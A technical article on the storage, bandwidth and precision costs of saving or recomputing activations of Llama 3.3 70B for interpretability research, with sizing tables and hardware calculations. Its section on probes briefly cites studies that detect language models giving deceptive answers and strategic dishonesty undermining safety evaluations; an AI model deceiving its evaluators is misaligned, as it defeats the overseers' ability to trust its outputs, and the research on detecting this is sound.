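# Storing or recomputing the activations of 70-billion-parameter language models: storage, bandwidth and precision

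## What activations are and why researchers save them

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a series of layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations, and each corresponds to one token at one point in the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, depends largely on recorded activations.

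Saving the activations of a model with 70 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) takes more than two terabytes per million tokens if a researcher keeps one vector per layer as 32-bit numbers, and some projects use billions of tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to store the activations, recompute them each time, or pass them straight to the program that needs them and then discard them. The example here is Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta published in December 2024, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read its activations.

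### One token through one layer

The model first looks the token up in a table and gets a vector of 8,192 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running record to which each of the 80 layers adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after any layer as a plain sum. After layer 40 it is

h₄₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a₄₀ + f₄₀)

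where h₀ is the starting vector and a and f are the outputs of the two blocks in each layer, attention and feed-forward.

Attention moves information between tokens. The block contains multiple heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the token's stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long in Llama 3.3 70B. The head takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, divides by the square root of 128, and applies a softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights for all tokens form the attention pattern. The head uses its weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to 8,192 numbers. The model adds the outputs of all the heads to the stream. In Llama 3 models, several queries share one key and one value, so there are fewer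 keys and values to record than queries.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 8,192 numbers. Llama uses a gated version, which computes two wide vectors and multiplies them element by element. The model adds the block's output to the stream too, and the next layer begins.

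Where information sits in the network can matter a great deal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment on prompts about facts, such as the city of the Space Needle. The experimenters added noise to the building's name, then restored single activations from a clean run to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Early feed-forward blocks mattered at the tokens of the name, and later attention blocks mattered at the last token. Recording only the last token would have missed the role of the early feed-forward blocks.

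A site is a place in the model where a researcher reads activations, and every layer has several. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used four: the residual stream after the layer, the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the feed-forward block's input and output as a pair. Researchers can also save the queries, keys, values and wide feed-forward vector. The size of all these activations grows in proportion to the length of the text. The attention pattern is a poor candidate for storage because each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length.

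Barez and colleagues number the stream by the layer that has just added to it, while Zhang and colleagues number it by the layer that comes next. Both surveys leave out normalisation, a rescaling that Llama applies to the input of each block. A file marked "layer 40" is therefore ambiguous unless someone records which convention it follows and whether the vectors were saved before or after normalisation.

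One more property of attention matters for cost. A mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. If the text already exists, the model can process all of its tokens in parallel, and this kind of forward pass is called prefill. When the model writes new text it has to go token by token, which engineers call decoding, and which uses the hardware much less efficiently. A researcher who wants the activations behind a model's own answers can save just the text and recover the vectors later with a single prefill, apart from small rounding differences. (During decoding, software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the "KV cache". That cache speeds up generation. Storing activations for research is a separate practice.)

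### What the records are for

A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses an activation to predict a property of the text, such as whether the model's answer is a lie. A successful probe shows that the activation contains this information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

Probes need labelled examples, which usually keeps the number of tokens small. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) saved one vector per response at each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. It used the last token, on the grounds that the model has committed to an honest or deceptive answer by then. One test used 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each of eight styles, such as pirate and Shakespearean, for a total of 3,200. The same test on Llama 3.3 70B would produce 256,000 vectors across its 80 layers. Saving one layer's activations for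 a very small corpus of 256,000 tokens would produce the same number.

Researchers may record every layer because it is hard to know beforehand which one will work best for a probe. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, probed Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for deception and found accuracy near chance in the early layers, a peak in the middle, and a slight decline towards the end. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) likewise trained one classifier per layer and kept the best. It used many token positions from each training example, and at test time it averaged the probe's score over every token of the response. Once the best layer is chosen, a probe like this needs activations from only that layer, but at many token positions.

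Some probing methods also reuse the same activations many times. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the direction it found from the activations. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. Saving the activations avoids running the language model again for each round.

Steering vectors need less storage than this. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The usual method is to take the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one. This requires only two running sums per site, so the program can discard each activation after adding it to a sum. Testing the vector requires running the model, because adding the vector changes what later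 layers compute, and saved activations don't include those new values.

The heavy demand comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z in which nearly all entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In the basic version, training minimises

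‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second pushes entries of z towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Zhang and colleagues say z is usually 16 to 128 times as long as the model is wide. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means between about 131,000 and just over a million features.

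An SAE has to see a lot of text because many of these features are rare and there are no labels to direct the training. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million features on activations from a single layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They counted a feature as dead only if it stayed at zero for 10 million tokens. In their GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so doubling the number of features requires about 57% more tokens.

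Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each site, so covering more layers increases the demand. He and colleagues trained 256 SAEs (some of them strictly transcoders, described below) on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four sites in each of its 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. Repeat training increases the demand further. Barez and colleagues warn that two SAEs with the same design and data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. They advise researchers to report how stable the features are, which requires training more than once on the same activations. He and colleagues also shuffled their activations before training, because activations from one document resemble each other.

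A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from its input, so it needs two vectors per token. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at each layer contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Covering all of Llama 3.3 70B would take 160 vectors per token, all available together because the transcoder trains on every layer jointly. A project that trains ordinary SAEs can instead finish one layer and delete its records before starting the next.

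### Number formats

The space a vector takes depends on how the computer stores each number. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets the range, and the rest hold a fraction that sets the precision.

| Format | Bits | Bytes | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
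| fp32 | 32 | 4 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| bf16 | 16 | 2 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| fp16 | 16 | 2 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| int8 | 8 | 1 | whole numbers | 127 × scale | depends on scale |
| int4 | 4 | 0.5 | whole numbers | 7 × scale | depends on scale |

The integer formats need a scale factor for each group of values. Suppose the largest value in a group is 12.7. With int8 the scale can be 0.1, so the computer stores 3.14 as 31 and reads it back as 3.1. With int4 the scale has to be about 1.8, so the computer reads 3.14 back as roughly 3.6. One very large value in a group makes the scale larger, and therefore the rounding coarser, for all the others.

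"Full precision" traditionally means fp32, but people also use it for activations saved exactly as the model produced them, which for Llama 3.3 70B and most other current models is normally bf16. Saving in fp32 takes twice the storage and may add no information, because converting a bf16 number to fp32 only appends sixteen zero bits. He and colleagues did all their work in bf16. From here on, full precision means fp32.

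### Three ways to supply activations

To cache activations, the researcher runs the model over the text once, writes the activations to disk, and reads them back for each experiment. Because later uses require only reading the saved data, caching suits repeated probes and SAEs with several settings. It needs enough storage, and disks and a network fast enough to keep the training program supplied with data. He et al. estimated that pre-saving activations for their work on the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2 TB of storage and throughput of at least 500 MB per second. The researcher must also choose the sites and tokens in advance, so a store containing only last-token vectors can't be used to study activations from the first sentence.

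Recomputing activations on the fly means storing only the text, at a few bytes per token, and running the model again whenever someone needs its activations. The researcher can change the site or the layer at any time. The model can sometimes stop early, because computing the stream after layer 40 requires only the first 40 layers. He and colleagues chose this option because of the storage burden, and report that a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor is enough to train SAEs on their model this way. The drawback they report is that training two SAEs of different sizes at the same site meant generating the same activations twice.

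With streaming, one group of machines runs the model and sends the activations to another group that trains on them, through a buffer that holds each vector only briefly. He et al. used a similar setup in which the model filled a buffer with activations in shuffled order, the SAE trained until half of them were used, and the model refilled the buffer. The model and the SAE took turns on the same processors, whereas in full streaming they run at the same time. Several SAEs can train on one stream using a single forward pass, but an SAE designed later can't use that stream because its vectors have been discarded.

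Which of these options uses the fewest resources, and what a researcher loses by choosing it, depends on the number of tokens and sites, how often the same vectors are reused, and how far the researcher can round or thin out the stored activations before the results change. Much of the experimental evidence comes from models much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, but the sizes of its activations can be calculated directly from its architecture.

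## How many bytes one token takes: calculations from the architecture

The size of an activation store is the product of four quantities:

bytes = tokens × layers × numbers per site × bytes per number

"Tokens" means the tokens whose activations the researcher keeps, which may be far fewer than the model reads. If there are several sites, the researcher repeats the calculation for each one and adds the results. The model's architecture fixes how many numbers a site has, and the researcher chooses everything else.

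*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model: 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, 64 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a feed-forward width of 28,672. Llama 3.3 came out after the paper, but the configuration file in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face lists the same dimensions. It also lists a head size of 128, as does the table for Llama 3.1 70B in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Meta's example code on the Hugging Face page *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* loads the model in bf16.

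Adding up the weights is a good check on these figures. Each attention block has two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 and two of 8,192 × 1,024, and each feed-forward block has three of 8,192 × 28,672. That makes 855.6 million weights per layer, or 68.45 billion in 80 layers. The table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token add 2.10 billion, for a total of 70.55 billion. This matches the count for Llama 3 70B in *Speculative Decoding*, a study of faster text generation by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). In bf16 these weights take 141 GB.

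### The residual stream

One residual stream vector has 8,192 numbers and takes 32,768 bytes in fp32 or 16,384 bytes in bf16. Saving the stream after each of the 80 layers takes 2.62 MB per token in fp32 or 1.31 MB in bf16. These totals exclude the vector that enters the first layer, because a program can look it up again from the token.

| Residual stream | Format | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
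|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | fp32 | 32.8 GB | 3.28 TB | 32.8 TB |
| One layer | bf16 | 16.4 GB | 1.64 TB | 16.4 TB |
| All 80 layers | fp32 | 2.62 TB | 262 TB | 2.62 PB |
| All 80 layers | bf16 | 1.31 TB | 131 TB | 1.31 PB |

Int8 takes half as much space as bf16 and int4 takes a quarter, plus a little for the scale factors. With one 2-byte scale for every 128 numbers, each 8,192-number vector needs 64 scales, or 128 bytes. That adds 1.6% to an int8 vector and 3.1% to an int4 vector.

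Meta measured 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a million tokens is about 4 MB of plain text. One layer's activations for that text take about 4,000 times as much space in bf16, and all 80 layers in fp32 take more than 600,000 times as much. In bf16, the residual stream at every layer takes as much space as the model's weights after about 108,000 tokens, which is less than the 131,072 tokens the model can read at once.

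Whether storage is a problem depends on the experiment. For Llama 3.3 70B, the deception-probe test described earlier, which stores one vector per layer for each of 3,200 responses, would take 8.4 GB in fp32 and fit on a laptop. Storing activations from a single layer of the same model for 40 billion tokens, the number Gao and colleagues used to train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, would take 655 TB in bf16 or 1.31 PB in fp32.

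These figures assume that the store contains only real tokens. When a model processes several texts together, the software usually pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to the same length. If a program pads every text to 2,048 tokens and the average text has 1,024, saving the whole array doubles the size of the store.

The same formula gives the sizes for the other models in the Llama 3.1 family:

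| Model | Layers | Width | One layer, fp32, per token | All layers, fp32, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 16.4 kB | 0.52 MB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 32.8 kB | 2.62 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 65.5 kB | 8.26 MB |

Activation storage per token grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The 70B model has 8.8 times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its stream takes only five times as much space across all layers and twice as much at one layer. This is because most weight matrices grow with the square of the width, while an activation grows in proportion to the width. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so as models get larger, recomputing an activation takes more arithmetic relative to the space saved. An experiment showing that recomputation is better for an 8B model therefore doesn't establish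 that it is better for a 70B model.

The calculations also apply to any model with the same shape. K2-V2, another open model on Hugging Face, has the same widths and the same number of layers and heads as Llama 3.3 70B, so a token takes the same space at every site within its layers. But its vocabulary is nearly twice as large, so the same text may become a different number of tokens.

### The other sites in a layer

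The stream after each layer is only one of the vectors the layer computes. The table lists the others in the order the model produces them.

| Site | Numbers per token | One layer, fp32 | All 80 layers, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (64 heads × 128) | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
| Keys (8 heads × 128) | 1,024 | 4,096 bytes | 0.33 MB |
| Values (8 heads × 128) | 1,024 | 4,096 bytes | 0.33 MB |
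| Head outputs (64 heads × 128) | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
| Attention output | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
| Mid-layer stream | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
| Feed-forward gate vector | 28,672 | 114,688 bytes | 9.18 MB |
| Feed-forward up vector | 28,672 | 114,688 bytes | 9.18 MB |
| Product of gate and up vectors | 28,672 | 114,688 bytes | 9.18 MB |
| Feed-forward output | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
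| Residual stream after the layer | 8,192 | 32,768 bytes | 2.62 MB |
| Total | 137,216 | 548,864 bytes | 43.9 MB |

The head outputs are the averaged values before the attention block's last matrix multiplies them. The mid-layer stream is the stream after the attention block adds its output and before the feed-forward block adds its own. The gate and up vectors are the two wide vectors in the feed-forward block, and the nonlinear function applies only to the gate vector.

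Saving everything in the table for a million tokens takes 43.9 TB in fp32 or 22.0 TB in bf16, nearly 17 times as much as saving the stream alone. The three wide feed-forward vectors account for 63% of the total.

Most projects need something in between. *Llama Scope* uses four sites, which require four different vectors per layer because the feed-forward output serves two of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, storing these vectors for all layers in fp32 would take 10.5 MB per token. The 160 vectors for a cross-layer transcoder would take 5.24 MB.

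The total of 137,216 numbers per layer excludes vectors that a program can calculate from those in the table without multiplying by a large matrix. These are the normalised inputs to the two blocks, the gate vector after the nonlinear function, and a second version of each query and key. Queries and keys have two versions because the model rotates them by an angle that depends on the token's position, and a researcher can save them before or after the rotation. Including all these vectors would add 54,272 numbers per layer, about 40%.

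The next-token scores at the end of the network are another candidate. For each token processed, the model computes one score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. In fp32, these scores take 513 kB, almost as much as the residual stream at 16 layers.

### What a program can rebuild from the stream

Much of the table is redundant. The product vector can be computed from the gate and up vectors with very little arithmetic. The attention output is the mid-layer stream minus the stream that enters the layer, and the feed-forward output is the stream after the layer minus the mid-layer stream.

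Subtraction can lose a block's output at 16 bits. Near 100, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If one coordinate of the stream is 100 and attention adds 0.2 to it, the model rounds the sum back to 100, and the subtraction gives zero. Saving the stream in fp32 doesn't recover the 0.2 if the model has already rounded the sum. A researcher who wants accurate outputs from individual blocks should save them directly.

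The queries, keys and values are also functions of the stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can compute a layer's keys and values by normalising the stream that enters it, multiplying by the layer's weight matrices and rotating the keys. In tests on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the rebuilt values matched the originals bit for bit. The keys did too, except in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, where the program also needs the token's position within the window. Llama 3.3 70B has no such layers. The result follows from the architecture, so it should also hold at 70 billion parameters.

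Recomputed vectors match the originals exactly only if the software does the same operations in the same order. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same prompts in batches of different sizes, with no randomness in token selection, and the average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens. They attribute the variation to differences in floating-point arithmetic. A researcher who recomputes vectors with different software or a different batch size should expect small discrepancies.

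Saving the stream can take more space than saving the keys and values. Qasim and colleagues report that on Google's Gemma 3 4B, one stream vector takes 5 KB per token while the keys and values take 136 KB, but this compares a single vector with the keys and values of every layer. Getting the keys and values of later layers from that vector means running the layers in between. Rebuilding each layer's keys and values directly requires the stream at every layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, that means saving 8,192 numbers per layer to recover 2,048, so a researcher who needs only the keys and values should save those instead.

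As a compromise between storing and recomputing, a researcher could save only the residual stream after layer 40, which takes 16,384 bytes per token in bf16, and later run the last 40 layers to get any site in them. This works because the stream at that point, for every token of a text, determines everything the model computes from the text afterwards. The store must include every token because attention in the later layers draws on all the earlier tokens. This method gives no access to sites within layers 1 to 40.

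### The key-value cache

Engineers who run language models often quote a much smaller figure for memory per token. Liu and colleagues calculate the key-value cache of Llama 3 70B at 16 bits as

80 layers × 2 × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 stands for keys and values. This is 320 KiB, in binary units of 1,024 bytes. It is a quarter of what the residual stream takes at the same precision, and 1/67 of all the sites in the table.

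Meta gave the model only 8 key-value heads to speed up text generation and reduce the memory needed for the cache. With one key-value head for each of the 64 query heads, the cache would be eight times as large, or 2.62 MB per token. The 320 KiB figure is far too low for estimating the disk space an activation store needs.

(Binary units can cause trouble of their own in large stores. A pebibyte is 12.6% larger than a petabyte, so the 2.62 PB in the table above is 2.33 PiB.)

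### Attention patterns

All the sites so far take a fixed number of bytes per token. Attention patterns grow with the square of the text's length instead. For a text of n tokens, the size is

bytes = n² × heads × layers × bytes per number

Llama 3.3 70B has 64 query heads in each of 80 layers, so every text produces 5,120 patterns.

| Length of text | All patterns for one text, fp32 | Average per token | Compared with the residual stream at all layers |
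|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.34 GB | 2.62 MB | the same |
| 2,048 tokens | 86 GB | 41.9 MB | 16 times |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.37 TB | 168 MB | 64 times |
| 131,072 tokens | 352 TB | 2.68 GB | 1,024 times |

At 128 tokens, the attention patterns take as much space as the residual stream, because 64 heads with 128 weights each make 8,192 numbers per token. Almost half of every pattern is zeros, since no token attends to later ones. A program that doesn't save these zeros needs about half the space, so its patterns exceed the residual stream only beyond about 256 tokens, but most documents are longer than that. Beyond 2,144 tokens, full patterns take more space than all eleven sites in the earlier table combined.

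The size of a corpus's attention patterns therefore depends on the length of its texts as well as the number of tokens. A million tokens take 42 TB in texts of 2,048 tokens and 168 TB in texts of 8,192. The size also depends on how short documents are combined. During training, Meta used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. With such a mask, a sequence of 8,192 tokens made of eight equal documents has an eighth as many attention weights to save as a single document of the same length.

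In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) put the memory needed for full attention patterns at terabytes beyond 100,000 tokens, and they propose a method that uses sparse patterns instead. For Llama 3.3 70B, the full patterns for a text of 100,000 tokens would take 2.56 TB per layer in fp32, or 205 TB for all layers.

In normal use the model never writes these patterns to memory. It runs attention with a fused kernel, a graphics processor program that combines several steps and keeps the intermediate results in a small, fast memory on the chip. For each block of queries and keys, the kernel computes scores, uses them to update a running average of the values, and discards the scores before moving to the next block. Qasim and colleagues cite FlashAttention, a well-known family of these kernels, as an example of recomputing the attention matrices when needed instead of storing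 them. To record patterns, a researcher has to replace the kernel with a slower version that writes them out, or calculate them separately.

Calculating them separately is usually the better choice, and there is a precedent from model training. A training program has to keep the activations from the forward pass until it uses them to update the weights. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out the memory this takes for each layer, in bytes, as

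s·b·h · (34 + 5·a·s/h)

where s is the length of the text, b the number of texts processed together, h the width of the stream and a the number of heads. The term with a second s in it comes from the attention patterns and related arrays. For GPT-3, with 96 heads, a width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, this term is 80, compared with 34 for everything else. By discarding this part and computing it again when needed, a program could save 70% of the activation memory for only 2.7% more arithmetic. The patterns take a lot of space but need very few operations per number, which makes them unusually cheap to recompute.

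The constants in the formula don't fit Llama, because they assume a feed-forward block without a gate and include dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero and requires storing extra data. The 2.7% is also a share of the computation in training, which includes both forward and backward passes. The imbalance between memory and computation still applies to Llama.

A program can rebuild an attention pattern from the stored queries and keys by repeating the dot products and the softmax. If the queries and keys were stored before rotation, the program has to rotate them first. In Llama 3.3 70B, eight query heads share each set of keys, so the queries and keys together have 9,216 numbers per token and layer, or 2.95 MB per token in fp32 across all layers. Storing them instead of the patterns takes 6.0 GB rather than 86 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, and 24 GB rather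 than 1.37 TB for 8,192 tokens.

The stream that enters the layer is slightly smaller still, at 8,192 numbers, and both the queries and the keys can be computed from it. This takes a normalisation and about 75 million multiplications per token and layer. A researcher who already has the stream at every layer can therefore compute any attention pattern without storing anything else, and only for the heads and texts of interest. The pattern of a single head over 8,192 tokens takes up 268 MB in fp32, which is small enough to compute, look at and delete.

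## How fast the data must move: bandwidth calculations

Even when the activations fit on the available disks, storing them can be impractical if the model produces them faster than the hardware can write them. The data rate is the number of tokens the model processes per second multiplied by the number of bytes stored per token. The bytes per token follow from the architecture, so only the model's speed has to be estimated.

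### How quickly the model produces activations

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For Llama 3.3 70B that makes 2 × 70.55 billion, or 1.41 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, give a more exact formula for a whole text:

operations = 2s·(A·h²·l + v·h) + 2s²·h·l

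where s is the length of the text, h the width of the stream, l the number of layers, v the size of the vocabulary, and A a constant that depends on the shape of the layers (12.75 for this model). The last term is the cost of comparing tokens in attention. For texts of 2,048 tokens the formula gives 1.42 × 10¹¹ operations per token, almost the same as the simple estimate. At 8,192 tokens it gives 6% more than the simple estimate, and at 131,072 tokens more than twice as much, so the model produces activations more slowly on very long texts.

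The hardware in this example is a server with eight H100s, a type of graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA makes for data centres. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion bf16 operations per second for each one, but this figure applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. For ordinary matrices the peak is half that, and Glenn Lockwood gives it as 989 trillion in his notes on the chip. If the GPUs reach 40% of this peak, the speed is

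8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ÷ (1.41 × 10¹¹) ≈ 22,400 tokens per second

This assumes that the text already exists, that the model runs in bf16, and that saving the activations doesn't slow it down. At this speed, a billion tokens take 12.4 hours.

The 40% is also an assumption, but a reasonable one. Kim and colleagues timed the H100 on single matrix multiplications with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). In most settings it reached about 55 to 70% of its peak on matrices 4,096 or 8,192 numbers wide, and only around 10% on matrices 1,024 wide. A whole model can't be faster than its matrix multiplications, and dividing it among eight GPUs makes the matrices narrower.

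NVIDIA's *Overview* of its TensorRT-LLM software reports that each H100 running the same model generated 398 tokens per second, with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 tokens of output per request. Each GPU must therefore have read about 3,180 input tokens per second, or 25,500 across eight GPUs. That is close to the estimate, although the test used FP8 weights, which double the chip's peak speed, and the GPUs spent part of their time generating text, which lowered the input rate. Counting input and output together, the GPUs reached only about a quarter of their FP8 peak. The benchmark supports the estimate's order of magnitude, but with less efficient software all the rates below would be proportionally lower.

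| What the researcher saves | Per token | Data rate at 22,400 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer, bf16 | 16.4 kB | 0.37 GB/s |
| Residual stream, one layer, fp32 | 32.8 kB | 0.73 GB/s |
| Residual stream, all 80 layers, bf16 | 1.31 MB | 29 GB/s |
| Residual stream, all 80 layers, fp32 | 2.62 MB | 59 GB/s |
| Every site in every layer, bf16 | 22.0 MB | 490 GB/s |

### From the GPU to the server's own drives

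Activations start in the GPU's memory and usually pass through the server's main memory, called host memory, on their way to a drive or a network. The table gives the nominal speed of each link in one direction.

| Link | Nominal speed |
|---|---|
| GPU memory, eight H100s together | 26,800 GB/s |
| NVLink, from one GPU to others in the server | 450 GB/s |
| PCIe Gen 5, from one GPU to host memory | 64 GB/s |
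| Local solid-state drives, eight together | above 50 GB/s |
| One 400 Gb/s InfiniBand network port | 50 GB/s |
| Writing to shared storage, per server | 2 to 20 GB/s |

GPU memory is fast enough to save the activations at every site, which would use less than 2% of its bandwidth, but it would fill up quickly. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, and the bf16 weights take 141 GB. Saving the residual stream at all layers in bf16 would fill the rest in 17 seconds, and saving every site would fill it in one second, so a program has to move the activations out almost as fast as the model computes them.

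Activations leave the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a server. NVIDIA's specification lists 128 GB/s for the H100, for both directions combined. According to the manual for NVIDIA's network cards, a PCIe Gen 5 connection has 16 lanes that each carry 32 billion bits per second, which works out to 64 GB/s each way.

The limit is either 64 GB/s or eight times that, depending on how the GPUs divide the model. The weights are too large for one 80 GB GPU, and the usual way to split them within a server is tensor parallelism. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works in the feed-forward block. Each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix, so it computes one part of the wide vector. It then multiplies that part by the matching rows of the second matrix.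 The result has all 8,192 numbers, but each is only a partial sum. The GPUs add their partial sums in an all-reduce, which leaves the complete output on every GPU. Attention works the same way, with each GPU handling some of the heads.

After the all-reduce, all eight GPUs have identical copies of the residual stream, so a program can save it from any one of them. Saving from all eight by mistake writes eight times as much data without adding information. A vector saved before the all-reduce has the expected length, but its values are wrong.

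This shortcut doesn't work for sites inside the blocks. When Llama 3.3 70B is split across eight GPUs, each has only eight query heads, one key-value head and 3,584 of the 28,672 numbers in a wide feed-forward vector, so the program has to collect the parts from all eight. The shortcut can also fail for the stream. Sequence parallelism, which Kundu and colleagues also describe, divides the tokens among the GPUs for steps such as normalisation, so at those points each GPU has the stream for only some of the tokens. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs, so the program must read the stream at layer 40 from the GPU that runs that layer.

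With tensor parallelism, one GPU's PCIe connection can carry the stream at all layers in bf16 (29 GB/s) and, barely, in fp32 (59 GB/s). Because every GPU has the same vectors, each can instead copy ten of the 80 layers, which cuts the load per connection to 3.7 GB/s in bf16. Saving every site requires each GPU to send 61 GB/s, even if the work divides evenly and each has its own PCIe connection. The theoretical maximum is 64 GB/s, which leaves almost nothing for overhead, so PCIe is the first link to run out of bandwidth. Host memory could also be a problem, since the data must be written to it and read back out. IBM's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* guide lists host memory bandwidth of over 200 GB/s for a server with DDR4, an older type of memory.

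The data next goes to the server's own drives. The DGX H100, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, has eight 3.84 TB solid-state drives that work as a single 30.7 TB volume. IBM gives a speed of over 50 GB/s for a similar amount of storage on drives that use the previous generation of PCIe. At that speed, the drives are the first link that is too slow for all layers in fp32, but only slightly, and newer drives may keep up. The drives can easily handle all layers in bf16 if they write at that speed, but IBM's figure may apply only to reading.

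Capacity is a bigger problem than bandwidth. At 29 GB/s, the drives fill up in 17 minutes, after 23 million tokens. Storing only one layer's activations in bf16 makes the drives last 23 hours, enough for 1.9 billion tokens.

### Shared storage and the network

Larger stores have to go on shared storage, which many servers reach over a network. NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* guide for clusters of DGX H100 servers sets three performance levels, named good, better and best. At these levels, one server should be able to write 2, 4 or 20 GB/s and read 4, 8 or 40 GB/s, respectively.

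The three write targets allow 5, 10 and 54 layers in bf16. All 80 layers exceed the highest target, so shared storage would be the first part of the path that can't keep up. Storage can accept data much more slowly than the network connection can carry it. *TIDE* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.56 GB/s for a single writer on a link that could carry 25 GB/s, which is enough for one layer in bf16 but not two.

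If a link is too slow, the job can still finish, but the GPUs have to wait. With a write speed of 20 GB/s, the model could run at 68% of its normal speed while saving all layers in bf16. With 2 GB/s, it would run at 7%, and a billion tokens would take seven and a half days instead of the 12.4 hours they take at normal speed.

A buffer in host memory helps only briefly if activations enter it faster than they leave. Lockwood describes how companies save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights and other data, during training. The GPU pauses only while it copies the data to host memory, and the processor then moves it to drives in the background. Park and colleagues do something similar with activations from an inference server. Long gaps between checkpoints give the slow links time to empty the buffer, but activations arrive continuously. If data enters host memory at 29 GB/s and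 leaves at 20 GB/s, the 2 TB of memory in a DGX H100 fills in about three and a half minutes. After that, the model can run only as fast as the slowest link allows.

Write speed is also limited when many servers write at once. For clusters of the newer B200 GPU, Lockwood converts NVIDIA's guidelines into 78 MB/s of writing per GPU at the standard level and 242 MB/s at the enhanced level. In NVIDIA's benchmark, each B200 processed about 10,900 input tokens per second with Llama 3.3 70B in a 4-bit format. If a researcher saved one layer's activations for these tokens in bf16 from every GPU in the cluster, each GPU would write 179 MB/s, more than twice the standard guideline. The H100s in the running example write only 46 MB/s each. For the next-generation Rubin systems, the standard guideline in NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* guide works out to about 0.63 GB/s of writing per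 server, the same as for the B200.

These numbers are low because ordinary language-model training reads very little data from storage. Lockwood estimates that a trillion tokens of training text take up only a few terabytes.

Streaming avoids the storage limit. According to NVIDIA, an InfiniBand port, the usual network connection between servers in such clusters, carries up to 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) in each direction. One port can therefore send all 80 layers in bf16 to another server that trains on them, and two ports can send them in fp32. The DGX H100 has eight ports for this traffic, totaling 400 GB/s, which still isn't enough for every site.

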